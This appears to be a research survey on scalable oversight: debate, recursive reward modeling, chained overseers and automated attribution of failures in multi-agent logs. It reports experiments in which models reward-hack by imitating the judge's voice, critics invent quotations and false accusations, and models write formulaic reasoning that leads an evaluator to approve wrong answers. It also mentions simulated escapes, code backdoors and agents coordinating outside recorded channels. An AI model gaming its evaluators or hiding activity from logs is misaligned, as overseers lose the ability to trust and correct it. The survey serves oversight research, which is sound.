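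The answer key can also be wrong, as Elasky and Nakasako found in earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks. Judges accepted 90 percent of the programs labeled wrong when they saw a debate, compared with 30 percent when they saw only the program. The researchers traced this apparent increase in errors to faulty task descriptions and tests. One task asked for a series of dates including both the start and end dates. From 1 to 10 January that makes ten dates, but the test accepted only nine. Both debaters wrote programs that produced ten, and the judge accepted them, which counted as an error. An automated review later flagged problems in 57 percent of the tasks.

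### What training does to a critic's reasons

A model trained against a judge may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better, which researchers call reward hacking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a critic prevents this. The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The model learned to solve each problem in the role of Alice. In the debate version, it also learned the role of Bob, who argued against Alice's solution. The judge voted eight times, so if six votes favoured Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

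Without Bob, Alice learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or a critic, and about 90 percent of her solutions contained them 30 percent of the way through training. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, her accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near that level. Peak accuracy was 72.6 percent without him and 77.3 percent with training on the correct answers, so debate closed 45 percent of the gap between those two methods. The judge's verdicts also stayed reliable for much longer with Bob.

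Bob's reasons were less impressive than the judge's verdicts. He sometimes pointed to steps that Alice had skipped, but he also quibbled about the wording of problems. Late in training he rarely conceded, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, so his objections were weak evidence of a flaw. In early trials without a word limit, he won almost every debate by writing at great length. The researchers had to limit his critiques to 50–150 words, which also left him less room to explain a subtle error.

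Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Bob responded by inventing quotations and falsely accusing Alice of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply made the verdicts more reliable, although she argued with capital letters and accusations. In another version, the researchers told both players to mislead the weakened judge. Bob kept inventing errors throughout training, but Alice's accuracy still peaked at roughly the same level as in ordinary debate. Training can evidently improve a model even when many of the reasons behind its rewards are false.

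Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of a study by Wells and colleagues from the same year. In that study, accuracy rose, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues suspect the results differed partly because the starting model in the Wells study had already nearly mastered its task.

Prover-estimator debate, where Bob gives probabilities instead of locating the flaw, has done worse in training. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, started both roles from a language model with one billion parameters and used multiple-choice questions about long passages. Larger models stood in for the human who settles the last claim. Bob learned to minimise the Brier score, which for each subclaim is

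(y − p)²

where p is his probability and y is 1 if the larger models judged the subclaim true and 0 if they judged it false. If he gives a probability of 0.8 to a false subclaim, his penalty is 0.64. Alice earned rewards for finding subclaims where he was badly wrong and for breaking the question down in ways that led to correct answers.

The protocol consistently failed to produce truthful reasoning. The players learned to exploit weaknesses in Bob's estimates or settled into uninformative play. Guan and Hou mainly blame the gap between the ideal players in the theory and those ordinary training produces, rather than the model's size. But a model this small may be unable to break down a long passage or estimate probabilities well, so the failure is weak evidence about larger models.

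Their setup does let readers examine Bob's errors closely, since each of his estimates can be compared with a verdict. But the scores can mislead. In a comparison without training, a few debates appeared to have a perfect Brier score of zero because Bob had failed to give a valid probability.

### Letting the debaters agree

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) dropped the requirement that the two models defend opposite answers. In their protocol, the models look for the specific premise or step they disagree on. After each turn, either model may keep its answer or adopt the other's. The researchers tested the protocol on 620 difficult questions where one model was initially right and the other wrong.

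Weak judges reached the right answer 62.1 percent of the time with disagreement resolution and 49.2 percent with debate, which is about as often as if they had guessed between the two answers. They scored 57.0 percent after reading separate arguments from models that never interacted. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the two models, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges but trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 points for two stronger groups. Jiang and colleagues think stronger judges can learn something from the conflict itself.

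The weak judges contributed very little. The two models reached agreement in at least 96 percent of cases, and one of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, then adopted their shared answer at least 99.5 percent of the time. So when a verdict was wrong, the models had nearly always agreed on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. On the hardest questions, Claude Sonnet 4 started with the right answer 63.6 percent of the time, but the judges chose it only about 38 percent of the time.

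The record shows which model abandoned the right answer and at which turn, so an overseer who later learns the answer can trace the mistake. This is an inference from the protocol, which Jiang and colleagues did not test. Agreement also makes attribution harder, because it removes the objection that an overseer might have tested. The protocol assumes that both models are honestly looking for the truth.

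### Checking the flaws that a judge cites

The judges in these experiments received no reward for giving true reasons. The training process for DeepSeekMath-V2, a mathematics model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025, does reward true reasons. A verifier reads a proof, lists its problems and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. If the verifier's reward depended only on matching experts' scores, it could earn the full reward on a bad proof by listing a problem that doesn't exist and giving the correct low score.

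DeepSeek therefore added a second verifier, which reads the proof and the first verifier's review. It scores whether the listed problems exist and whether they justify the score. The first verifier's reward is then:

correct format × agreement with the experts' score × quality of the reasons

Suppose the experts gave a proof 0, and the verifier also gives it 0 but cites a gap that isn't there. The agreement is 1 and the quality is 0, so the reward is 0.

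In DeepSeek's tests, the average quality score of the reviews rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before. An experiment that scored only verdicts would not have detected this improvement. But the second verifier also supplied the quality scores, so part of the gain may be that the first verifier learned what the second one accepts. The second verifier starts from the listed problems, so it can miss a flaw that is not on the list. A similar check on the tree program would have confirmed that the bound was wrong but might not have examined the numbering of parents.

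### Telling a judge's error from a debater's

To tell whether the judge or a debater was at fault, an overseer needs to know whether the answer was right and whether the objections to it were true:

| Answer | Objection | Verdict | Who made a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | names a real flaw | accept | proposer and judge |
| wrong | none | accept | proposer, critic and judge |
| wrong | names only a false flaw | reject | proposer and critic, and the judge if it relied on the objection |
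| right | names a false flaw | reject | critic and judge |
| right | none | reject | judge |

A judge who rejects a wrong answer because of a false objection still reaches the right verdict, so counting wrong verdicts misses the mistake. Finding such cases requires checking the objection as well as the answer, as Recchia and colleagues do with their datasets and DeepSeek does with its second verifier.

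Researchers can also change one participant and keep everything else the same. Elasky and colleagues gave the transcripts from the larger Qwen pairing to a stronger judge. Under consultancy, the stronger judge scored 0.805 and the original judge scored 0.692, so many of the original errors came from the judge's weakness. Under debate, the stronger judge scored 0.837 and the original scored 0.833, which suggests that most of the remaining errors came from the debaters. However, the stronger judge was the same model as the debaters, so it may have shared their blind spots.

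Kenton and colleagues kept Alice's solutions fixed and used the correct answers to train Bob in two ways. Bob learned to classify the solutions accurately when that was his task, but he improved only slowly when his task was to convince the judge of the right verdict. A critic can therefore recognise an error but fail to get the judge to act on it. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or that its votes were too noisy, but Bob's explanations may also have been poor.

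These comparisons show where errors come from on average, but to find out who was at fault in a particular debate, an overseer has to test the objection itself. This is easy when running a program can show whether the objection is correct. It is much harder in a field like medicine, where clinicians working alone named the same problem as another clinician in only about a third of the flawed answers.

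## Experiments with evaluators that supervise other evaluators

An overseer who can't test an objection alone could ask an AI assistant for help, and a second assistant to check the first. Recursive reward modeling trains systems with evaluators arranged in this way. In principle, people could use the training records to find which evaluator made a mistake, but there is very little direct evidence that they can. The main experiments were designed to improve answers or to help people notice flaws, and none included a fault planted in one evaluator of a hierarchy to measure how often investigators would find it.

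### From the first evaluator to the last

One of the examples that Leike and colleagues give is an AI that runs experiments and writes research papers. Suppose it will report on drug trials, and a developer trains it in three rounds:

1. People judge whether short descriptions of statistical tests match the data. A reward model learns to predict their judgments, and a first agent trains against it until it can check statistical tests.
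2. People judge reviews of whole experiments, with the help of the first agent's reports on the tests. A second reward model and a second agent learn from these judgments.
3. People judge finished papers, with the help of the second agent's reviews. A third reward model learns from them, and a third agent learns to write papers.

The scheme assumes that evaluating work is easier than doing it, and that each assistant's task is simpler than the task of the agent it helps to train. Now suppose the third agent writes a paper that wrongly concludes that a drug works. The error could have entered in several places:

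| Where the error entered | What went wrong | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Base feedback | In round 1, people approved a kind of test that doesn't suit the data | Statisticians disagree with the original ratings |
| An assistant | The ratings were right, but the first agent approves such tests anyway | Statisticians agree with the ratings but not with the agent's report |
| The combination | The reports were right, but the person judging the paper overlooked one | The overall judgment doesn't follow from the reports |
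| The list of questions | Nobody asked how many patients had dropped out | Every report is true, and none covers dropouts |
| The final reward model | People marked such papers down, but the reward model scores them highly | The score differs from people's ratings of the same papers |
| The writing agent | The reward model scores the paper low, but the agent writes it anyway | The low score itself |

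The list of questions matters because an agent may do anything with an aspect of the work that nobody assesses. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose the list and another look for omissions.

They also expect that developers may train all the agents together, perhaps with shared parameters or as copies of one agent. An investigator could still find a wrong report, but the developer could no longer replace the assistant without changing the agent it helped to train.

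### Eighty-five answers and fifteen checks

Suppose the overall judgment of a paper rests on four narrower answers, each of those rests on four more, and each of those on another four, for a total of 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 answers. If the overall judgment is wrong, investigators check the four answers directly below it and whether the judgment follows from them, which takes five checks. If one of the four answers is wrong, they repeat the procedure there. After at most three rounds, or 15 checks, they find either an answer that doesn't follow from the ones below it or a wrong answer at the bottom level. The tree may contain other faults.

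The saving in checks depends on investigators being able to judge answers near the top, but people only needed assistants because those answers were too hard to judge unaided. Suppose the investigators can judge the 64 bottom answers and can tell whether any other answer follows from the four below it, but can't judge whether the middle answers are correct. If the overall judgment is wrong but follows from its four parts, they know that at least one part is wrong but can't tell which. In the worst case, they have to check all 85 steps.

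Investigators could ask an assistant to judge the intermediate answers, but that assistant may have made the original mistake or learned from the same bad ratings. Errors also accumulate across checks. If each of 15 checks is independently right 95 percent of the time, all 15 are right only 46 percent of the time. The search is most useful when investigators have a separate source of truth, such as a later trial of the same drug or experts with plenty of time.

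Tracing an error also requires complete records. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) describes models that work on a subtask separately and discard the reasoning once they have an answer. This keeps mistakes in the discarded reasoning from directly affecting other subtasks, although a wrong answer can still affect them. But unless the developer saves the reasoning, investigators who find a wrong answer will have no record of how the model reached it.

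### How often a chain of overseers holds

If four stacked evaluators are each right 95 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, all four are right about 81 percent of the time (0.95⁴). The final verdict may be right more often, since a later evaluator may catch an earlier mistake.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often a chain would hold against models trying to defeat it. A trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one, and every step must succeed. They had language models play four games that stand in for a single step, and gave each model an Elo rating, the kind of rating that chess players have. If the opponent's rating in the game is d points above the overseer's, the overseer wins with probability

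1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

Adding steps makes each contest easier but creates another chance to fail. For example, suppose the final opponent is 800 points stronger than the first overseer in general ability, every such point is worth one point in the game, and the game gives the overseer a 400-point advantage over an equal. With n equal steps, d is 800/n − 400:

| Steps | d | Chance that each step holds | Chance that all hold |
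|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | −200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | −300 | 85% | 27% |

Against an opponent 400 points stronger in general ability, the overseer's estimated success rate in the actual games was 51.7 percent for debate, 13.5 percent for Mafia (a game of finding a hidden traitor), 10.0 percent for spotting backdoors in code and 9.4 percent for preventing a simulated escape. A debate judge who guessed would be right half the time, so the debate figure is less impressive than it looks. Engels and colleagues estimated the results of a whole chain by multiplying those of single steps, without running one. They acknowledge that dependence between the steps could make errors grow or shrink.

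These figures measure whether oversight fails, but attributing an error also requires knowing where it failed. In the four-step example, step 1 is the first to fail in 36 percent of the failures and step 4 in 16 percent. Without further evidence, step 1 is the best guess, but it would be wrong nearly two times in three. Locating the first failure matters for repair because a failure at step 1 makes an untrustworthy model the overseer at step 2, and fixing the later steps would not help.

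### Mistakes that evaluators share

The 81 percent figure depends on mistakes being independent, which is doubtful. Several studies, including *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), have found that models from different companies tend to make the same errors.

Shared mistakes raise the chance that all four evaluators are right. If the four always went wrong together, that chance would be 95 percent. But none of them would catch another's mistakes, whereas an independent evaluator looking at the same answers would catch 95 percent of them. Overseers would also lose their easiest clue about where to look, which is disagreement between evaluators. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that an error common to a whole panel of judges changes the average score without causing any disagreement.

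Ensembles of similar models may do little to reduce mistakes, although Leike and colleagues hoped that ensembles of agents might dampen them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine leading models carried only about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. The formula that Emadi uses for parallel attempts then gives a correlation of about 0.39 between judges, which means that even an unlimited number of them would carry only as much information as about 2.6 independent judges. The panel's majority verdicts were 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than independence would predict, and the panel did not meaningfully outperform its best single member.

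Using a different kind of judge doesn't necessarily help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster type of judge, at scoring work against a rubric. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The study lists several possible causes, including overly literal reading, unstated scoring conventions, similar training and disagreement among the human raters, but the researchers couldn't determine from their data which of them explained the shared errors.

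Training can make the problem worse. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how models that set tasks and models that solve them can increasingly agree on wrong answers. It also warns that graders can become more lenient, which raises scores without improving ability. Developers could probably tell a lenient grader from a better agent by having the new grader regrade old answers.

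In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model earned reward according to an evaluator's answers to questions about its solutions. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed, while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write formulaic reasoning that led the evaluator to approve wrong solutions. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for 1 percent of the prompts prevented the collapse. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) similarly concludes that recursive self-evaluation needs evidence independent of both the actor and the judge. The 1 percent result is encouraging because a small set of known answers could also help overseers notice when an evaluator has gone wrong, but for many of the tasks that motivated recursive reward modeling, nobody has even that share of the answers.

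### Summaries of summaries

The first large experiment close to recursive reward modeling was on summarising books. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. An average book had about 200 passages at the lowest level and 20 summaries at the next. People could judge a single summarisation task in minutes, while reading a whole book took them more than 12 hours.

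The tree made some errors easy to trace. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter shows that he wants a dance, but the model had only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. A reader who doubts the claim can follow it down the tree to that passage. The summary was a reasonable reading of the passage, so the error came more from the program that split up the book than from the model.

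Wu and colleagues asked people to judge each summary only against the text it directly summarized. A summary that faithfully repeated a false statement could therefore get a good rating. That is a fair rating of the step that produced the summary, but it lets the false statement pass into higher-level summaries. Summaries of whole books received much lower ratings than those from any of the separate tasks, which Wu and colleagues attributed to errors accumulating at each level. They thought letting people consult the original book might have helped, but the models of the time couldn't take in enough text.

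Other failures had no faulty step. If an author builds up a character's resentment through small details, each chapter summary may reasonably leave them out, and the book summary will then miss a central theme. An investigator could check every node of the tree and find nothing wrong.

Tracing a claim through a summary was also much easier than tracing a fault in training. Wu and colleagues never found out why the last of the largest models they trained on whole trees was noticeably worse than the one before. They considered poor input summaries, noisy ratings and a bad choice of training tasks as possible causes. The reward model had not become much worse at the lower-level tasks, so they suspected that the problem lay elsewhere, but they couldn't rule out a bug or bad luck.

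### Critiques that help people evaluate

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested one link in the chain of evaluators, in which a person evaluates an answer with an assistant's help. They trained a model to write summaries about a given topic and to criticise them. In one example, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that the kingdom is in a video game.

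In a study by Saunders and colleagues, people who saw up to eight of a model's critiques found about 50 percent more flaws than people working alone. The researchers also had writers produce misleading summaries and record the flaw they had planted. People found the planted flaw 45 percent of the time with assistance and 27 percent of the time without it. This directly tests whether an evaluator finds a known flaw in the work, but not whether anyone can find a flaw in the evaluator.

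The assistance didn't seem to make people much less careful about which critiques they accepted. The writers of the misleading summaries considered 71 percent of the critiques valid when people had help and 73 percent when they didn't, which leaves more than a quarter invalid in both cases. People edited only 15 percent of the model's critiques that they used, so developers who record which critiques came from the model could often tell whether a bad one began with the assistant or with the person.

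Saunders and colleagues also compared how well the model could recognize a flawed summary with how well it could explain the flaw. They found no clear sign that this gap closes as models get larger, and suggested that models may have relevant knowledge that they don't put into critiques. Such a model can help the next evaluator detect an error without helping to locate it. These models are now very old, and current ones write far better critiques, but the gap is still worth measuring.

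### Components with known roles

In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), published by the research organisation Ought, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argue for building AI systems from parts that people understand. They compare such a system to a space telescope, which engineers expect to work, even though nobody has launched an identical one, because they understand its modules and how these fit together. If each part has a clear role and developers train it only to perform that role well, they can judge long-term work without waiting for its results, and the system has less opportunity to game a measure of success.

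Naming a system's parts doesn't ensure that each part does what its name suggests. MuZero, an AI that learned to play Go and chess, has a network that supposedly predicts the next state of the game. But its developers trained all its networks together to win, so this network needn't represent anything a person would recognise as the next position. Stuhlmüller and Byun admit that training a system end to end in this way can almost always improve it on a given measure, and that the parts soon lose their separate meanings. Recursive reward modeling faces the same pressure if its agents train together.

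Ought's experiments are the closest thing to direct evidence of attribution. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) worked on a system that answers questions about a paper by selecting the most relevant paragraph and then writing an answer from it. They built a tool that records the input and output of each step. They then compared the final answers with correct ones and looked through the records of the failures.

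In one task, the system had to say whether a medical trial used a placebo. It got 14 trials wrong, and in all 14 the selection step had missed the clearest statement that the trial used one. In ten, it had found no evidence of a placebo. In the other four, it had found a partial mention, but the writing step failed to conclude that there was a placebo. Selection is the decisive error in those four too, since selecting a better paragraph would probably have led to the right answer. But Chen and colleagues' definition places the fault in the writing step, because the system could still have recovered after the selection error.

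Reppert and colleagues replaced a procedure that selected a single paragraph with one that examined every paragraph and also looked at each group of patients in the trial. Accuracy rose from 71 to 98 percent. According to the records, nearly all the improvement came from examining every paragraph. But a simple keyword search scored 94 percent, so this was not a hard task. On the harder task of describing the placebo, accuracy rose from 25 to 65 percent.

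The second task was to report how well patients had kept to their treatment. The system was right 53 percent of the time. In 51 of its errors, it said the paper didn't mention adherence when it did, and all 51 came from the selection step. The researchers then supplied the correct paragraphs and left the writing step alone, which raised accuracy to 77 percent. This counterfactual test also showed that perfect selection would leave nearly a quarter of the answers wrong. Improving both steps brought the working system to 70 percent. The same changes raised accuracy from 38 to 69 percent on questions about language-processing papers, a field they had not been designed for.

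The gains are good evidence that the diagnoses were useful. But the developers always had the correct answers, the system had only two main steps, and neither step was an evaluator. Nobody independently checked the diagnoses either. *GrowLoop* (2026) proposes a reward model with a separate part for each criterion, so that developers who change one criterion can retrain only that part. This is closer to what recursive reward modeling would need, but its designers have not yet tested it.

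One reader of Ought's essay doubted that large modular systems are easier to debug. The reader expected to be better at predicting the failures of a system trained for a known outcome than those of an equally capable program with thousands of lines of human-written code. On this view, people should spend their limited time specifying the outcome better. Another reader thought that whoever maintained a modular system would face strong pressure to train it end to end.

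The first objection is hard to dismiss, because ordinary software is made of parts with known roles and can still be very difficult to debug. But predicting a failure is different from finding out why it happened. Investigators can test recorded sub-answers, even if there are thousands of them, while a system trained end to end may not produce any. The book summaries suggest a more serious limit, since the result can be wrong even when every part does its job.

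Giving each part a clear role also does little to show what happens inside it. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* (2023), which mainly discusses a different version of the proposal, describes a hypothetical AI that reasons unseen for five hours and then proposes to send an email. Investigators could trace a failure to the email, but they would have no record of the reasoning that produced it. Stuhlmüller and Byun want to limit how much unseen reasoning each part does, which would leave fewer errors of this kind.

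## Tests of finding the responsible agent and step in logs

A monitored system leaves a log of its actions and often of its written reasoning, but someone still has to search that log for the fault. Since 2025, researchers have directly tested how well language models can do this, so the evidence on attribution is much better for monitoring than for recursive reward modeling.

### Three ways to read a log

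Who&When, the dataset of labelled failures that Zhang and colleagues published in May 2025, contains two kinds of log. Of these logs, 126 come from teams of agents that a program assembled for the task, and they have at most ten steps each. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents that can browse the web and read files, and they have between 5 and 130 steps.

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o look for the mistake in three ways. In the all-at-once method, the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, it reads one step at a time and stops at the first mistake it sees. In binary search, it chooses which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this on the chosen half until one step is left. Binary search can't recover from a wrong choice. A log of 128 steps takes seven choices, and if each is right 80 percent of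 the time, all seven are right only 21 percent of the time.

All-at-once was best at naming the responsible agent, with 53.5 percent accuracy, and step-by-step was best at finding the step, with 14.2 percent. Both figures are averages over short and long logs, with and without the right answer to the task. All-at-once found the step 8.7 percent of the time on average, less often than a random guess would at 11.6 percent (19.1 percent in the short logs and 4.2 percent in the long ones). In the longest logs, the accuracy of all three methods fell to nearly zero.

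The methods were more useful for finding a weak component than for explaining a single failure. All three correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as the cause of the most failures, even though they were often wrong about individual logs. That may be enough for a developer deciding which agent to improve.

### Newer models and more careful procedures

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models on the same task. GPT-5.6 Terra had the best step accuracy on short logs, at 52.4 percent, and Claude Opus 4.8 had the best on long logs, at 39.3 percent. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82.1 percent of the long logs.

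These figures come from a small number of logs. The paper doesn't give the size of its test sets, but every percentage is a multiple of 1/63 for the short logs or 1/28 for the long ones, so the researchers probably tested on about half of the dataset. The best results for finding the responsible step would then be 33 of 63 short logs and 11 of 28 long ones, with 95 percent confidence intervals of roughly 40 to 64 percent and 24 to 58 percent. The improvement since 2025 is too large to be luck. The ranking of the new models is much less certain, since Opus 4.8 beat Opus 5 by only one log in the long set.

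In *RAFFLES*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2025) kept older models and improved the procedure. A judge proposes a step and argues separately that the step is a mistake, that no earlier mistake was critical, and that correcting it would have saved the run. Three evaluators each check one of these arguments and give a confidence score out of 100, and a simple rule gives a fourth score for whether the proposed step matches the log. If the four scores total more than 350, the search stops. Otherwise the judge reads the criticism and tries again.

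With Claude Sonnet 4, this procedure found the responsible step in 51.6 percent of the short logs and 27.6 percent of the long ones. The same model scored 29.4 and 3.4 percent when it answered in one go. A short log cost about 12 cents and took 16 seconds, while human experts spent an average of 27 minutes on each log in the dataset. In about a fifth of the short logs, the judge kept the same wrong answer through every round, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to overconfident evaluators.

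A version of the procedure found the first wrong step in 75 to 85 percent of cases on three sets of mathematics solutions. Agent logs are evidently harder, partly because their mistakes include omissions and poor choices as well as invalid steps.

Long logs are another difficulty. *Where Did It All Go Wrong?* (Banerjee, Nair and Borogovac, 2025) describes a system that compresses them, keeping the full text of the step under examination and its immediate neighbours, the main reasoning from steps two or three away, brief outcomes from steps four to six away, and only milestones from the rest. Three analysts with different instructions, such as to demand strong evidence or to question assumptions, then vote, with each vote weighted by the analyst's confidence. The system raised step accuracy on long logs to about 27 percent but helped much less on short ones, where there is little to compress.

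*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* instead starts from the step where the failure becomes visible and works backwards through the information each step used. A model then marks where an error entered, where later steps passed it on and where an agent corrected it. A separate search looks for loops, in which agents repeat an action without making progress. Removing this search cut step accuracy on short logs from 50.0 to 33.3 percent, so a method that looks only for a chain of errors would miss many of these failures.

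| Method and model | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues, step-by-step, GPT-4o | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Banerjee and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.2% | 27.2% | 67.9% | 26.8% |
| Zhu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 | not compared here | 51.6% | not compared here | 27.6% |
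| *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, GPT-4o | 66.7% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Zheng and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Zheng and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

In the table, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, does about as well with a careful procedure as models from 2026 do with direct prompting. Using a careful procedure with the newer models might do better still, but the table contains no such test and leaves out the strongest models of late 2026. The long logs may also differ between studies. Zhu and colleagues report an average length of 51 steps and Zheng and colleagues report 29, so the two groups either counted steps differently or used different logs.

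If the labelled mistakes tend to fall at particular points in a log, a method can score well by learning where to guess. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) identifies this as the main confound in tests of step attribution, and therefore reports each score as a gain over a baseline that uses position alone. Compared with a baseline, 52 percent on logs of at most ten steps is less impressive than it looks, because a random guess gets 19 percent.

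### Signals inside the model

Zheng and colleagues also examined seven smaller open models, with between half a billion and seven billion parameters. As such a model reads a log, it represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers took the list x at the end of each step and trained a probe, a simple formula that turns the list into a score:

s = w · x + b

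The weights w and the constant b come from training on logs with a known faulty step. On a new log, the probe picks the step with the highest score.

The probes found the faulty step more often than the models' own answers did, for all seven models and both kinds of log. With the best of three prompts, Qwen 2.5 7B named the faulty step in 14.3 percent of short logs and 7.1 percent of long ones, while its probe found it in 47.6 and 28.6 percent.

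Some of this information can reach the answer. Attention heads are small components that move information between parts of the text, and Zheng and colleagues looked for heads that tended to focus on the faulty step. They then found other heads that strongly influenced which step number the model wrote, and adjusted these to favour the step the first group picked out. This method, called grafting, beat the best prompt in every comparison. Qwen 2.5 7B rose to 30.2 percent on short logs and 10.7 percent on long ones.

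The finding suggests that a model may have useful information about the fault even when it answers poorly. It's harder to say how much. The probes learned from labelled failures and the prompted models didn't, so part of the gap may come from the extra training. A probe could also learn that mistakes tend to occur at certain positions or in certain agents' turns. The researchers trained probes at two places in every layer of each model but didn't explain how they chose which one to report. If they chose the one that performed best on the test logs, the scores would be too high, especially with only 28 long logs.

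A probe gives only a location, so an overseer could use it to decide where to read first but would still have to work out what went wrong there.

### What fuller logs add

Most logs in Who&When record what each agent wrote but not everything it read. Suppose a browsing agent reports last year's prices. If the log omits the agent's instructions, an investigator can't tell whether another agent asked for the wrong year or the browsing agent misread a correct request. Chen and colleagues estimate that at least 21 percent of the failures in Who&When are impossible to attribute reliably from the outputs alone.

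Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failures from three systems, including one that repairs software. Its logs contain the full input to every step, the tools' responses, and the system's design and settings. The best method that only read the logs was an agent that could look up whichever parts it needed. Its accuracy depended heavily on what the logs included:

| What the investigating agent could see | Right agent | Right step |
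|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No system design or settings | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

With the same model and the same failures, better records nearly doubled the number of responsible steps the model found. This is some of the clearest evidence that attributability depends on the protocol as well as on the investigator.

Letting the investigating agent return to a suspect step, change it and re-run the system added less, raising step accuracy from 30.3 to 33.3 percent. The agent could test only the steps it already suspected, and early mistakes were often not among the obvious candidates. In Magentic-One's logs, step accuracy was 8 percent for faults in the first third of a run and 52 percent for faults in the last third. Chen and colleagues suggest that bad early plans leave no visible sign until later work fails.

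A perfect score may not be possible, because people don't always agree on the labels. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) describes 486 failures that three annotators each labelled. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement on the critical step was 0.91 for customer-service runs averaging 29 steps and 0.67 for programming runs averaging 120. The labels are least certain for the long runs, where overseers most need automatic attribution.

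Planting the errors avoids this problem. *ReCast* (2026) uses the Who&When Pro dataset, whose 12,326 failures all began as successful runs. Its makers inserted one error into each run and kept the run only if it then failed. The cause is known, so no annotator has to imagine what would have happened without the error. But planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, and runs with one planted error can't be used to test whether a method works when a failure has several causes.

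### Records built for causal attribution

All these methods assume that the log can be trusted and that some agent is at fault. Du and Chen designed Audita, their system of signed and cited messages, for cases where both assumptions may be false. Each message also includes the change its author meant to cause in the world, so after an accident the software can check whether a command took effect. If a locked safety gate stopped a robot from carrying out a dangerous order, that order didn't cause the accident.

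Audita also needs a list of each agent's duties so that it can treat a missing message, such as an emergency stop that a supervisor should have sent, as a possible cause. Its final verdict includes separate findings on whether an agent had a duty, whether it broke that duty, whether the breach made a difference, and how much harm followed. If an agent's carelessness changed nothing, Audita finds that the agent breached its duty but did not cause the harm.

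In one test, a team of language-model agents solved school mathematics problems while researchers introduced faults. Three agents worked out answers and a fourth had to combine them. In at least 95 percent of the failures, an agent's wrong answer and the combining agent's failure to deal with it were joint causes. A method that names only one responsible agent would miss one of these causes. Du and Chen see a similar pattern in Who&When, where in 58.7 percent of the logs an agent with a checking or coordinating role stayed silent through the decisive error and was not labeled responsible.

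The average distance between the assigned and true degrees of responsibility was 0.59 for a language-model judge and 0.16 for the version of Audita that doesn't see the right answers. In a separate simulation of 300 factory accidents where nobody was at fault, Audita blamed nobody, while the judges named a culprit every time, even though the prompt offered "none" as an answer.

The comparison favours Audita somewhat, because Du and Chen defined the true degrees of responsibility using the same theory that their software applies. The comparison also used only simulated accidents. On the ordinary logs of Who&When, which nobody can re-run, a stripped-down version named the right agent in 40.8 percent of cases, slightly below the three language-model judges tested alongside it. So the advantage comes from the records and the re-runs, and an overseer with neither gains little.

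Better records also have drawbacks. Exact replay requires fixed model weights and a repeatable environment, which a developer who rents a model from another company may not have. The computation doubles with each extra suspect and takes about a second with eight. When agents sent 31 percent of their coordination outside the recorded channel, Audita missed some of the responsibility but never blamed an innocent agent in 1,200 trials. The finding of fault also depends on the duties that people write down, and changing only those duties reversed it in 69.8 percent of cases.

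### Whether written reasoning gives the real cause

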